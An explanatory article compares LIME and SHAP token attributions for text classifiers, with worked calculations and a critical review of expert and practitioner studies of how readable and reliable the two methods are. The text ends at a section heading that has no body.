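# How experts compare LIME and SHAP explanations of text classifiers

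## How LIME and SHAP assign scores to words

LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model. For a text classifier, which assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, both methods score words or groups of words. A positive score means the word pushed the classifier towards the class in question, and a negative score means it pushed the classifier away. A set of these scores is usually called a token attribution. A token is a unit of text, typically a word or part of a word.

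*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of one text and takes the word scores from that model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which calculates the scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

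Some people find LIME easier to read, others find SHAP more informative, and some researchers doubt that word scores help users at all. They disagree partly because the two methods calculate scores differently, so a score of 0.3 does not mean quite the same thing in LIME as in SHAP.

### What a classifier puts out

Most of the classifiers discussed here are transformers, a family of neural networks that includes the language model BERT. A transformer classifier cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises these lists over many layers, each time mixing in information from the other tokens. Finally, it computes one number per class and rescales these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. In *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an example from the SHAP library's documentation, a transformer given a comment on a film returns 0.0012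 for "negative" and 0.9988 for "positive".

Those two numbers are the entire output, and they do not show which words produced them. Inspecting the network does not help much either. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, put BERT's size at roughly 340 million parameters, too many for anyone to read through and find the reason for one decision. The layers also make each word's effect depend on the words around it, so the model has no fixed table of word weights to look up.

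LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP need no access to the network's internals, only the ability to send it texts and record its outputs. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes their common idea as switching tokens on and off. An "on" token stays in the text, an "off" token is removed or replaced, and the change in the output shows how the token affected it.

A small example will make the differences between the methods easier to follow. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, trained a BERT classifier to find reports of architecture technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the structure of a software system that make it costly to maintain later. One of the reports that the researchers labelled as such debt, from the Apache Camel project, concerns cyclic dependencies,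 in which parts of a program depend on one another in a circle. Suppose that such a classifier receives a text of only three words, "remove cyclic dependency", and that its probability for the debt class varies as follows when some of the words are missing. (The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Words present | Probability of "debt" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| remove | 0.25 |
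| cyclic | 0.30 |
| dependency | 0.40 |
| remove, cyclic | 0.40 |
| remove, dependency | 0.50 |
| cyclic, dependency | 0.85 |
| remove, cyclic, dependency | 0.93 |

Alone, "cyclic" raises the probability by 0.10 and "dependency" by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.65. The extra 0.35 comes from the combination, yet a method that gives each word one score has to allocate it to one or both words.

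### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME first lists the distinct words in the text and makes altered copies of it, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it picks a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then deletes that many words at random. A row of ones and zeros records which words remain. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so a word that appears four times in a bug report gets a single score. LIME's documentation advises turning this setting off only if the classifier uses word order in some way. Transformers do, so by that advice the default is the wrong choice for them. With the setting off, LIME scores each position separately and replaces each deleted word with a dummy word.

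The classifier then computes a probability for the class under study for every copy. This step takes the most computation because the classifier runs once for each copy.

The copies do not count equally. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explanation that is right in the vicinity of the text, even if it would be wrong elsewhere, so a copy that has lost few words weighs more than one that has lost many. For text, LIME measures the distance with the cosine of the angle between the row of ones and zeros for the copy and the row of ones for the original. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight then depends only on the share of words deleted. If a copy has lost $s$ of $d$ distinct words, its weight is

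$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight falls off. The default is 0.25 (the library writes it as 25, because it multiplies distances by 100). In a text of ten words, a copy with one word missing gets a weight of 0.98, a copy with five missing gets 0.50, and a copy with nine missing gets 0.02.

LIME now looks for the linear model that best reproduces the classifier's answers on the copies. It chooses an intercept $\beta_0$ and one coefficient $\beta_j$ per word so as to minimise

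$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the classifier's probability for copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy still contains word $j$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is a weighted sum of squared errors. The second, the ridge penalty, discourages large coefficients, but Mardaoui and Garreau point out that it has little effect with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words. The coefficients are the word scores. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) uses the same weighting and ridge regression in its analysis of LIME on a model built on attention, the operation by which transformers mix information between tokens.

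LIME limits the number of words in an explanation because, Ribeiro and colleagues argued, nobody can take in hundreds of contributing words, even if each weight is available for inspection. Their formula minimises the sum of the simple model's unfaithfulness and its complexity, and for text they set the complexity to infinity if the model uses more than $K$ words. In practice they first selected $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to zero, and then fitted the weights by least squares. The LIME library's default limit is ten words. With that limit, its default procedure fits all the words once and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

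The three-word example has only eight possible texts, so we can do the fit by hand. If all eight count equally, a word's score is the average probability of the four texts that contain it minus the average of the four that do not. For "cyclic" that is 0.62 minus 0.3375, or 0.2825. "Remove" gets 0.0825 and "dependency" gets 0.3825. With an intercept of 0.105, the linear model predicts 0.8525 for the full text, where the classifier's probability was 0.93. For the empty text it predicts 0.105, against the classifier's 0.20. Both predictions are too low because a model that only adds up word scores cannot reproduce the jump in probability when "cyclic" and "dependency" appear together.

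LIME's closeness weighting changes the scores. With three words, the weights are 1 for the full text, 0.76 for a text with one word missing, 0.24 for a text with two missing and 0.0003 for the empty text. If each of the eight texts is included once with these weights, the scores become 0.091, 0.370 and 0.470. Both words of the phrase score higher because the fit now depends more on nearly complete texts, where deleting either word also destroys the phrase. The prediction for the full text improves to 0.911. The prediction for the empty text is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a probability, but LIME isn't designed to be accurate that far from the full text.

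The software would still return slightly different numbers, because LIME includes the original text in its sample only once. The random draws never reproduce it, since each deletes at least one word. Among 5,000 samples of a three-word text, the original is therefore a single row next to hundreds of copies of each shorter version. With this included, and ignoring the tiny ridge penalty, the scores average roughly 0.05, 0.33 and 0.43, and the linear model's prediction for the full text falls back to 0.85. The scores can therefore add up to something other than the classifier's prediction, which is 93 per cent for this text. LIME does report the linear model's prediction for the text and a measure of how well the model fits the samples, so users can check both.

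Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values when the sample is large enough, and that these values are sensible for some simple classifiers. For small decision trees, for example, LIME gives large scores to the words that determine the decision. But the sample size their theorem requires grows very steeply as the number of distinct words increases and the bandwidth narrows, so the theorem gives little assurance about long texts at default settings. They also found no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, with the same text and classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted that a classifier may be so far from linear, even close to the text, that no linear explanation can be faithful to it.

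### SHAP: an average over every order

SHAP starts with the same on-and-off texts but computes the scores differently. It treats the text as if it were built from nothing, one word at a time, and credits each word with the change in probability when it is added. The credit depends on the order. "Cyclic" gets 0.10 if it comes first, but 0.45 if it comes after "dependency", because it then completes the phrase. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

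"Cyclic" comes first in two of the six possible orders and gets a credit of 0.10 in each. It comes last in two others and gets 0.43 in each, because adding it raises the output from 0.50 to 0.93. In the remaining two it comes second, and gets 0.15 after "remove" and 0.45 after "dependency". The six credits add up to 1.66, so their average is about 0.277. The same procedure gives "remove" about 0.077 and "dependency" about 0.377.

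The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of words, $S$, comes before word $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{M\binom{M-1}{|S|}} \Bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Bigr)$$

$M$ is the number of words in the text, and the sum runs over every set $S$ of words that excludes word $i$. $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only those words are present. The term in brackets is the change in the output when word $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the $M$ words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

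The three scores add up to 0.73 because each order starts at the output for the empty text, 0.20, and ends at the output for the full text, 0.93, so the credits along the way always total the difference. In SHAP, the starting point is called the base value. The rule that the scores sum to the prediction minus the base value is called local accuracy, or completeness. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, from the documentation of shapiq, another library for computing Shapley values, gives a real example. A sentiment model scores the sentence "I really loved this amazing film" at 0.472 against a base value of zero, and the word scores add up to 0.472. "Amazing" receives 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, while the remaining words get little, and "this" is slightly negative.

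Lundberg and Lee also showed that Shapley values are the only scores that meet three requirements. Their result covers all methods, including LIME, that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from features that are present or absent. The contributions must add up to the prediction. A feature missing from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not go down. This is a strong argument for using Shapley values to divide a prediction among features, but it depends on the classifier's outputs for partial texts and does not show how readers will understand the scores.

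The theorem also shows exactly where the two methods part. Lundberg and Lee found that one can obtain the Shapley values from LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear regression on texts with words switched off, by dropping the penalty and replacing the closeness weights with these:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of words and $|z|$ the number still present. They called the resulting procedure Kernel SHAP. The formula gives an infinite weight to the full text and to the empty one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, sets out what this means in practice: the regression treats the two extremes as hard constraints, and the linear model has to pass through both of them exactly. In the three-word case the six texts in between each get a weight of one third.

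The contrast is clearer in a longer text, such as one of ten words. Kernel SHAP gives a version missing one word the same weight as a version with only one word left. LIME gives the first about forty times the weight of the second. LIME's scores therefore mainly describe what happens when a few words are removed, while SHAP's describe the effect of adding a word at every stage from an empty text to the full one. I do not think either is obviously the correct measure of how much a word mattered.

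Lundberg and Lee define the base value as the model's average output when none of the features are known. For text, the SHAP library usually simplifies this by replacing each hidden token with a mask token, a placeholder that many transformers have in their vocabulary, or with an ellipsis if the model has none. According to SHAP's documentation, this step produces a single masked version and does no averaging. The base value is therefore the classifier's output for a text made of placeholders. Classifiers can produce odd outputs for such texts, as they can for LIME's texts with missing words.

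### Scoring phrases to save computation

The Shapley formula requires a text for every combination of words. Three words give eight combinations and twenty give about a million, so the full calculation is infeasible for a bug report of a few hundred words. Sampling reduces this number, but Mindful Modeler still estimates at least a couple of hundred calls to a language model for a short input.

For text, the SHAP library offers a shortcut called the partition explainer. It builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into small groups, and the small groups into larger ones, up to the full text. It then divides credit from the top of the tree down. At each fork, a group's credit is the average of the effect of switching it on while the other group is off and the effect of switching it on while the other group is on. The explainer never tests combinations that cut across groups, such as half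 of one phrase with half of another. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who bargain in teams.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the rule as a recursion. Their paper is about images, but the formula is the same for any tree with two branches at each fork. If a group $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and token $i$ is in $T_1$, then

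$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

where $Q$ is whatever is already switched on elsewhere in the text. When the recursion reaches a group that it does not split, it measures the effect of switching on the whole group and divides it equally among the tokens inside.

In the example, if the tree joins "cyclic" and "dependency" first and then adds "remove", the phrase raises the probability by 0.65 when "remove" is absent and by 0.68 when it is present. Its score is the average, 0.665. "Remove" raises the probability by 0.05 without the phrase and by 0.08 with it, so its score is 0.065. The scores again total 0.73, but the calculation takes four calls to the classifier instead of eight. It also credits the 0.35 to the phrase as a whole, without splitting it between the two words.

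If the explainer then splits the phrase, it needs the remaining four texts and assigns 0.2825 to "cyclic" and 0.3825 to "dependency". The equally weighted linear fit gives the same scores, because with this tree both calculations average a word's effect over the same four contexts. These scores differ slightly from the plain Shapley values. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a notebook in an older copy of the documentation, states that with unlimited evaluations the partition explainer agrees with the library's exact and permutation explainers. That can be true only when all three use the same tree.

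The saving in computation grows with the length of the text. According to SHAP's documentation, exact computation with a balanced tree grows quadratically with the number of tokens, while for the other general-purpose explainers it grows exponentially. Rashid and colleagues derive a matching figure for the number of model calls, on the order of four to the power of the tree's depth. A text of 64 tokens, with a tree six levels deep, would need thousands of calls, while the full Shapley formula would need about 18 quintillion.

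Even a few thousand calls are too many for routine use, so the explainer limits how many it makes. It splits the group with the largest total score first, then the next largest, and stops when it reaches the limit. Any group still unsplit gets a single score. According to the same notebook, this is reasonable for text because credit for a contiguous chunk makes sense there, which is less true of tabular data. The size of the groups therefore depends partly on the wording and partly on how much computation the user allows.

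The procedure also involves no random sampling, so repeating it with the same text, tree and budget returns the same scores. LIME's scores can change between runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

Side by side, the calculations for the three-word text look like this.

| Calculation | remove | cyclic | dependency | Predicted for full text | Predicted for empty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
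| Shapley values | 0.077 | 0.277 | 0.377 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Owen values, phrase split | 0.065 | 0.2825 | 0.3825 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.0825 | 0.2825 | 0.3825 | 0.8525 | 0.105 |
| Linear fit, LIME's closeness weights | 0.091 | 0.370 | 0.470 | 0.911 | −0.02 |
| The same with LIME's random draws (average) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

All five rank the words in the same order, so someone who only wants to know which word mattered most could use any of them, at least for a text this simple.

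### What the reader sees

LIME and SHAP both produce a list of labels and numbers, which a plotting library then draws. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) illustrates this with languages written from right to left. For Urdu or Arabic, the library often drew the labels backwards or with broken letters, although the numbers were sound. Because the scores are separate from the plot, one can draw LIME scores in SHAP's style or the other way round. In practice, most people see each method in the display that comes with it, and the two displays differ enough to affect how readers interpret them.

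By default, LIME shows a horizontal bar chart of at most ten words, ordered by the size of their scores. The direction and colour of each bar show which class the word counts towards. Beside the chart are the classifier's probabilities and the text, with the charted words highlighted in the same colours, more strongly for larger scores. In the original paper, the classes were "Christianity" and "Atheism", for messages from online discussion groups, with one class shown in green and the other in magenta. Words outside the list are not highlighted, so the reader cannot tell a word that narrowly missed the list from one that had no effect.

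SHAP's default text plot colours the whole passage, with red for parts that raise the output and blue for parts that lower it. An axis above the text marks the base value and the prediction, which the software labels f(x). Red and blue segments along the axis show the size of each part's effect, and their net effect accounts for the distance between the two marks. For the example, the marks would be at 0.20 and 0.93, with a long red segment for "cyclic dependency" and a short one for "remove". Pointing at a piece of text underlines its segment on the axis, and clicking it shows its score.

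SHAP's documentation page *text plot* includes a film review for which the model's output rises from a base value of −2.17 to a prediction of 3.63. "But" contributes 2.49, "lovable" 2.39 and "impressive" 2.22. Thirteen tokens saying that the film is neither a masterpiece nor "crap" appear as one block with a score of 0.98. The software merges tokens when they have strong joint effects or when the explainer never separated them, and the blocks look the same in both cases.

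The figures in that plot are log-odds rather than probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the 0.9988 for "positive" in the sentiment example above becomes 6.72 on the axis of its SHAP plot. The change in probability that a word's score represents depends on the starting probability. A contribution of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. LIME's text explainer works on probabilities, so anyone who compares the two default charts may be comparing numbers in different units.

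### The words for judging an explanation

Researchers judge LIME and SHAP explanations by a few criteria, and studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different ones.

Sutoyo and colleagues had experts rate explanations for accessibility and informativeness. Accessibility is how easily people, including those without technical training, can understand and use an explanation. Informativeness is how well an explanation gives people the information they need to support a decision. The definitions, adapted from earlier work, describe the model as usable or informative, but the experts applied them to the model's explanations.

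Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) calls it crucial because an unfaithful explanation can give people a false sense of understanding.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person would consider good reasons. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, but the two can differ greatly, as the atheism example shows. One of the classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues explained was right on 94 per cent of texts outside its training set, and LIME's chart for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words. These are absurd reasons for calling a message atheist. But "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier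 could easily have learned to depend on the word, so the explanation was very probably faithful even though it was implausible.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the text. Schoenegger and colleagues test the first case as consistency and the second as continuity. They add a third condition, contrastivity, which requires clearly different explanations for two similar texts that receive different labels. Without this condition, a method that returned the same scores for every text would count as perfectly stable.

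## The case for LIME as the clearer explanation

People who favour LIME put accessibility ahead of the other criteria. Readers learn nothing from an explanation they cannot understand, however faithful, stable and detailed it is. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin limited the number of words in a LIME explanation for this reason.

LIME's default bar chart also takes very little background knowledge to use, whereas readers can fully understand SHAP's text plot only if they know what the base value is and which units the axis shows. In an example from Sutoyo and colleagues, the SHAP axis for a bug report runs from 0.21 to 0.93. A project manager would easily understand the 0.93, which is the probability that the report describes architecture debt. The 0.21 is harder to understand because it is the base value, usually the model's output for a text of placeholders, and few managers have had a reason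 to think about that.

On this view, SHAP's additional detail has a drawback, because anyone who gives up on the plot gets no explanation. Sutoyo and colleagues also cite an argument by Kumar and colleagues that explanations such as SHAP's are not always easy to understand and often clash with what people expect. One can check whether readers find LIME clearer by asking them.

### Ten experts rate both methods

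Sutoyo and colleagues showed experts LIME and SHAP explanations of their BERT classifier, which detects architecture technical debt. The texts were issues from ten large open-source projects, recorded in Jira, a tool software teams use to track bugs and planned work. The classifier's best F1 score was 0.72 when borderline issues counted as debt, and 0.68 for clear-cut cases alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged issues that really are debt, with recall, the share of debt issues that the classifier flags. A classifier with these scores makes many mistakes, so a faithful explanation of it will sometimes show bad reasons.

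The researchers invited 17 academics, all at the rank of associate professor or above and with at least five years' experience in technical debt or software architecture. Ten took part. In an online questionnaire they looked at predictions for both classes, along with the LIME and SHAP explanations, and rated each method against eight goals on a five-point scale. These are the mean ratings:

| Goal | Meaning | LIME | SHAP | LIME minus SHAP |
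|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | People can understand and use it, even without technical training | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Causality | It helps to find possible causes, for later testing | 4.10 | 3.10 | 1.00 |
| Fairness | Decisions are free of bias | 3.80 | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Transferability | It works in other contexts | 3.50 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| Trustworthiness | The model will act as intended | 3.40 | 3.10 | 0.30 |
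| Confidence | It shows how certain a prediction is | 3.70 | 3.50 | 0.20 |
| Interactivity | Users can query or adjust it | 3.50 | 3.30 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | It gives enough information to support a decision | 3.30 | 3.50 | −0.20 |

LIME scores higher than SHAP on seven of the eight goals, with an overall average of 3.66 against SHAP's 3.15. Accessibility and causality account for nearly two thirds of the total difference.

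The causality score is odd because both methods hide words and record how the output changes, so neither has a better claim to reveal causes. Sutoyo and colleagues connect the score with LIME's visual aids, which made the influential words easy to find and, in their view, the causal relationships easier to understand. If so, the causality rating is partly a second rating of clarity. LIME's lead on fairness is also hard to take at face value, since both methods explained the same classifier.

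The comments mostly fit the ratings. One expert wrote that LIME's bar charts and highlighted text "would help someone without the expertise". Another found the SHAP plot "much more confusing to someone who may not have expertise in machine learning", but thought SHAP's highlighted text gave better insight into the classifier's decisions than LIME's. Several experts liked SHAP's thorough breakdowns. Several also wanted improvements to both methods, such as interactive elements and a filter for irrelevant words like "from" and "camel", which the explanations had highlighted.

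Five of the ten experts preferred LIME overall, for its clarity and ease of use. Four preferred SHAP for its depth, and one found the two equally effective. Sutoyo and colleagues call this a "clear preference" for LIME and write in their conclusion that most experts preferred it.

They advise practitioners to prioritize accessible, intuitive explanations. They suggest LIME for communicating with a broad range of stakeholders, and SHAP for technical teams and cases that need a detailed justification. They also advise researchers to adapt explanation methods to particular fields and to agree on standard ways of comparing those methods.

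### How far ten ratings go

A five-to-four split is not a clear preference. The usual check is a sign test, which leaves out the undecided expert and gives the probability that nine people choosing at random would split at least this unevenly. That probability is 1.0, because nine votes cannot split more evenly than five to four. At least eight of the nine experts would have had to agree for this probability, the two-sided p-value, to fall below 0.05.

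The vote also does not show that experts are indifferent. By the standard exact calculation, it is compatible with anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent of experts who have a preference favouring LIME, so a sample of this size could easily miss a strong preference in either direction.

The accessibility ratings are better evidence. Sutoyo and colleagues give the means without any measure of spread, so nobody can test the differences from the published figures alone, but one can work out some limits. Every mean is a whole tenth, as one would expect if each of the ten experts gave one whole-number rating per method and goal. On that assumption, the 1.6-point gap in accessibility is significant at the 5 per cent level in a paired t-test, which compares two sets of ratings from the same people, as long as the differences between each expert's two ratings have a standard deviation below about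 2.2 points. Only severe disagreement among the experts would produce a larger standard deviation on a five-point scale, so this gap is probably not due to chance. For the gap in causality the limit is 1.4 points, which is much easier to exceed.

Gaps of 0.2 or 0.3 cannot reach significance in this test, whatever the individual ratings were. Half of the eight goals have gaps this small, namely trustworthiness, confidence, interactivity and informativeness. The evidence for SHAP's one win is therefore as weak as the evidence for LIME's three narrowest wins.

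A larger problem with the accessibility score is that its definition includes users without technical training, but no such users took part. Both comments above are predictions about what "someone" without expertise would make of the charts. Professors of software engineering may be good at predicting this, particularly if they teach, but their comments don't necessarily mean that they had trouble with SHAP themselves.

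This may be why the vote was so close. If the experts had chosen mainly for clarity, LIME, which scored 4.00 for accessibility, would probably have easily beaten SHAP, which scored 2.40. The four who chose SHAP may have found it readable enough, or they may have found it harder but worth the effort. The mean scores don't show which. Either way, the study gives more support to the claim that LIME is easier for beginners than to the claim that experts want the easier explanation.

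The raters were also researchers, whereas the advice is for working developers and their managers. Sutoyo and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they wanted informed judgement, not a representative sample. Yet they conclude that both methods significantly improved practitioners' understanding and trust, although they recruited no practitioners and did not compare the experts' understanding with and without explanations. Each method also appeared in its own display, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between LIME and SHAP comes from the methods themselves.

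*Why model why?* (2020) reports interviews with six people who were new to such explanations, three of whom knew nothing about machine learning. They were asked about LIME's output for a model built on tabular data, and rated its interpretability 3.66 on average. After a short introduction to the charts, four of them noticed that the reported fit of LIME's linear models was low, which made them worry about the reliability of the prediction. This is encouraging for LIME, since a reader who spots a poor fit has understood something important about the explanation. But the sample was very small, and the interviews covered only LIME, so they cannot show that SHAP would have done worse.

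### Support from defect prediction

Sutoyo and colleagues cite a survey of people who work in software to support this. Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy (2021), in *Practitioners' Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models*, found that LIME was the most popular technique for understanding why a model had flagged a particular file. Defect prediction models estimate which files are likely to contain bugs. They work from tables of measurements, such as the number of lines or recent changes in a file, not from text.

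Jiarpakdee and colleagues recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using its filters to select people who worked in software and IT. Half described themselves as developers and 42 per cent as managers. Participants looked at sample charts for Lucene, an open-source search library, and rated each type of chart for usefulness, insightfulness and quality. Quality meant roughly how well they could understand the information. SHAP and a related method, BreakDown, were a single option in the survey.

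| | LIME: positive | LIME: negative | BreakDown/SHAP: positive | BreakDown/SHAP: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 76% | 6% | 50% | 18% |
| Insightfulness | 68% | 8% | 58% | 12% |
| Quality | 66% | 4% | 52% | 26% |

In some ways this is stronger evidence than the ten experts' ratings, because the survey had five times as many participants, who worked in the industry and rated what they themselves could use. A statistical test that sorts options into distinct groups also placed LIME above BreakDown/SHAP on all three questions. One respondent called LIME "easy to understand", while another found useful information in the BreakDown/SHAP chart but said it "lacks a clean readability".

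The survey is much weaker evidence about SHAP. Jiarpakdee and colleagues merged BreakDown and SHAP because, they argued, both provide the same information. But BreakDown adds the features in a single order and credits each one as it goes, whereas SHAP averages over many orders. The list of charts shown to respondents includes BreakDown but not SHAP, so they may never have seen a SHAP chart. The researchers also limited the charts to five of the 65 measurements in the data to keep them readable. SHAP's text plot for a long bug report has far more to show than those charts did.

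The type of data matters as well. For tabular data, LIME turns each measurement into a condition, such as "more than 100 lines of code", and scores that condition. This shows a developer both which measurement counted and where the threshold lies. The researchers listed more kinds of information in the LIME chart than in the BreakDown/SHAP chart, and one respondent liked that LIME's showed "what's already ok and what's need to improve". LIME's text charts cannot offer this, because a word in a bug report has no threshold. LIME may have done better in the survey partly because it was more informative, which is the opposite of the usual argument about text.

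Respondents' opinions differed widely. One found LIME "too confusing" and ranked it last of the six options. Another praised it but did not want to read ten charts for ten files. Jiarpakdee and colleagues concluded that no technique suits everyone and called for explanations designed for software teams.

### Clear, but reliable?

An easily understood explanation can still give the wrong reasons. Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021) raised this problem for LIME and BreakDown in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, responding to an earlier paper in which Jiarpakdee's group reported good results for both. They used the same data, 32 releases of nine Java projects, but changed how they built the prediction model. They then explained the same files again and counted how many of the ten most important measurements stayed the same.

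| What changed | LIME: measurements in common | BreakDown: measurements in common |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of buggy and clean files in the training data | 61% | 71% |
| Type of classifier | 56% | 64% |
| Version of the project used for training | 52% | 59% |
| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

The agreement is even weaker than these figures suggest, because some of it would occur by chance. The researchers first filtered out overlapping measurements, leaving only 22 to 27, and two lists of ten drawn at random from so few would share about 40 per cent. For one file in ActiveMQ, a messaging program, two types of classifier both predicted a bug, but LIME's two lists shared only two measurements.

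Shin and colleagues' experiment does not quite establish their conclusion that both methods are too unreliable for practical use. A new classifier may well rely on different measurements, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Showing that LIME was at fault would require knowing which measurements each classifier used. In the published version, *An Empirical Study on the Stability of Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, the researchers state that they did not set out to evaluate the accuracy of the explanations. They also fixed LIME's random seed, so their figures exclude the variation LIME can show between runs on the same classifier.

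In practice, a team that retrains its classifier for each release may get different reasons for the same file, even if the prediction stays the same. Shin and colleagues showed such pairs of explanations to 14 graduate students with some experience of Java. For each of three kinds of question about a prediction, 10 to 12 of them disagreed that their understanding had stayed the same. The students evidently understood the charts and changed their minds accordingly, so if one of the explanations was wrong, its clarity would have made it more persuasive.

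Shin and colleagues also compared the explanations for 90 correctly flagged files by hand with the bug reports and the code that fixed the bugs. No LIME or BreakDown explanation matched the actual cause. For instance, the bugs in the ActiveMQ file came from a misused variable and an incorrect condition, but LIME's chart listed general measurements of the file and its history. The researchers found this unsurprising, since a model given only such measurements cannot identify a faulty line.

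This objection applies less to text. Developers often describe the problem in words in a Jira issue, so an explanation that highlights "cyclic dependency" can point to the actual problem. Readers therefore have a better chance of checking whether the reasons make sense.

### LIME on a hate-speech classifier

In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) tested LIME with users on a transformer text classifier. They trained BERT to recognise counter speech (replies that push back against hateful messages) in YouTube comments, and it was right about 73 per cent of the time.

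The researchers compared LIME with two methods that, unlike LIME, need access to the network's internals. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input, moves step by step towards the real one, and measures how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. GlobEnc traces how much each token contributes as information passes through the transformer's layers. The researchers did not test SHAP, so the study can show that people like LIME, but not that they prefer it to SHAP.

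In one task in a study by Böck and colleagues, participants saw five comments with each method's explanation in its original display, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. LIME had the highest average for understandability, sufficiency, trustworthiness, satisfaction and helpfulness. Its averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.4, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 for Integrated Gradients and 2.0 to 2.8 for GlobEnc. Even LIME's best average was not far above the middle of the scale. Its lead over GlobEnc was significant on all five measures, but its lead over Integrated Gradients was of marginal significance. The p-value was 0.049 for understandability, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.052 for satisfaction, just above it. The study does not report how many people took part.

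LIME's explanations may have been better in content as well as easier to read. When the researchers deleted each method's highest-scoring tokens from the texts, the classifier's output fell more consistently for LIME than for the other two methods. But LIME calculates its scores by deleting words, so this test suits it particularly well.

The other task was a forward simulation, in which participants predicted the classifier's answers. They did this for five comments, first without any help and then again with the explanations from each method. This time Böck and colleagues showed all three methods in the same display, with green and violet highlighting. Accuracy rose by at least 12.9 percentage points with each method's explanations. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the comments were the same each time and the unaided round always came first.

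Although people had rated LIME clearest, it did not help them most here. Participants did 2.9 points better with Integrated Gradients than with either LIME or GlobEnc, a small difference on only five comments. They were nevertheless least confident in their guesses with Integrated Gradients (2.7 out of 5) and most confident with no explanation (3.6). Their confidence with LIME was 3.0.

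## The case for SHAP as the more informative explanation

People who prefer SHAP point out that a word loses much of its meaning on its own. "Connection" in a bug report could refer to a network link, a database session or a relation between two files. A transformer processes the word together with its neighbours, so the classification may depend on what the report says about the connection. A score for "connection" alone leaves that out. SHAP's partition explainer can give one score to several neighbouring words, so the reader sees them as a phrase.

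Scoring phrases also reduces the influence of unnatural test texts. LIME's random deletions often leave fragments that nobody would write, whereas SHAP's partition explainer starts with whole groups of words. According to SHAP's documentation, the total credit for a group of closely related features therefore does not depend on how they behave when the explainer separates them.

The other argument for SHAP is that its scores add up to the prediction, so readers can tell how much of the prediction particular words account for. In one example from SHAP's documentation, a film reviewer likes *Life Stinks*, a Mel Brooks comedy, but the sentiment model gives the review a probability of less than 2 per cent of being positive. In log-odds, the output falls from a base value of −0.72 to −4.13. The two words of the title contribute −3.88, which is more than the whole fall, and the rest of the review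 contributes about +0.5. The model seems to have scored the title as criticism. LIME might well have listed "Stinks" too, but its scores don't add up to the prediction, so a reader could not be sure that the title explained the whole mistake.

A complete explanation can still lack detail. In the same review, a passage of 157 tokens gets a single score of −0.09. Nothing in it may have mattered, or large positive and negative effects may have cancelled out. In a review of the television series *Bromwell High*, a block of 82 tokens gets +1.31, and the reader cannot tell which part influenced the model.

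### Three raters and 3,090 issues

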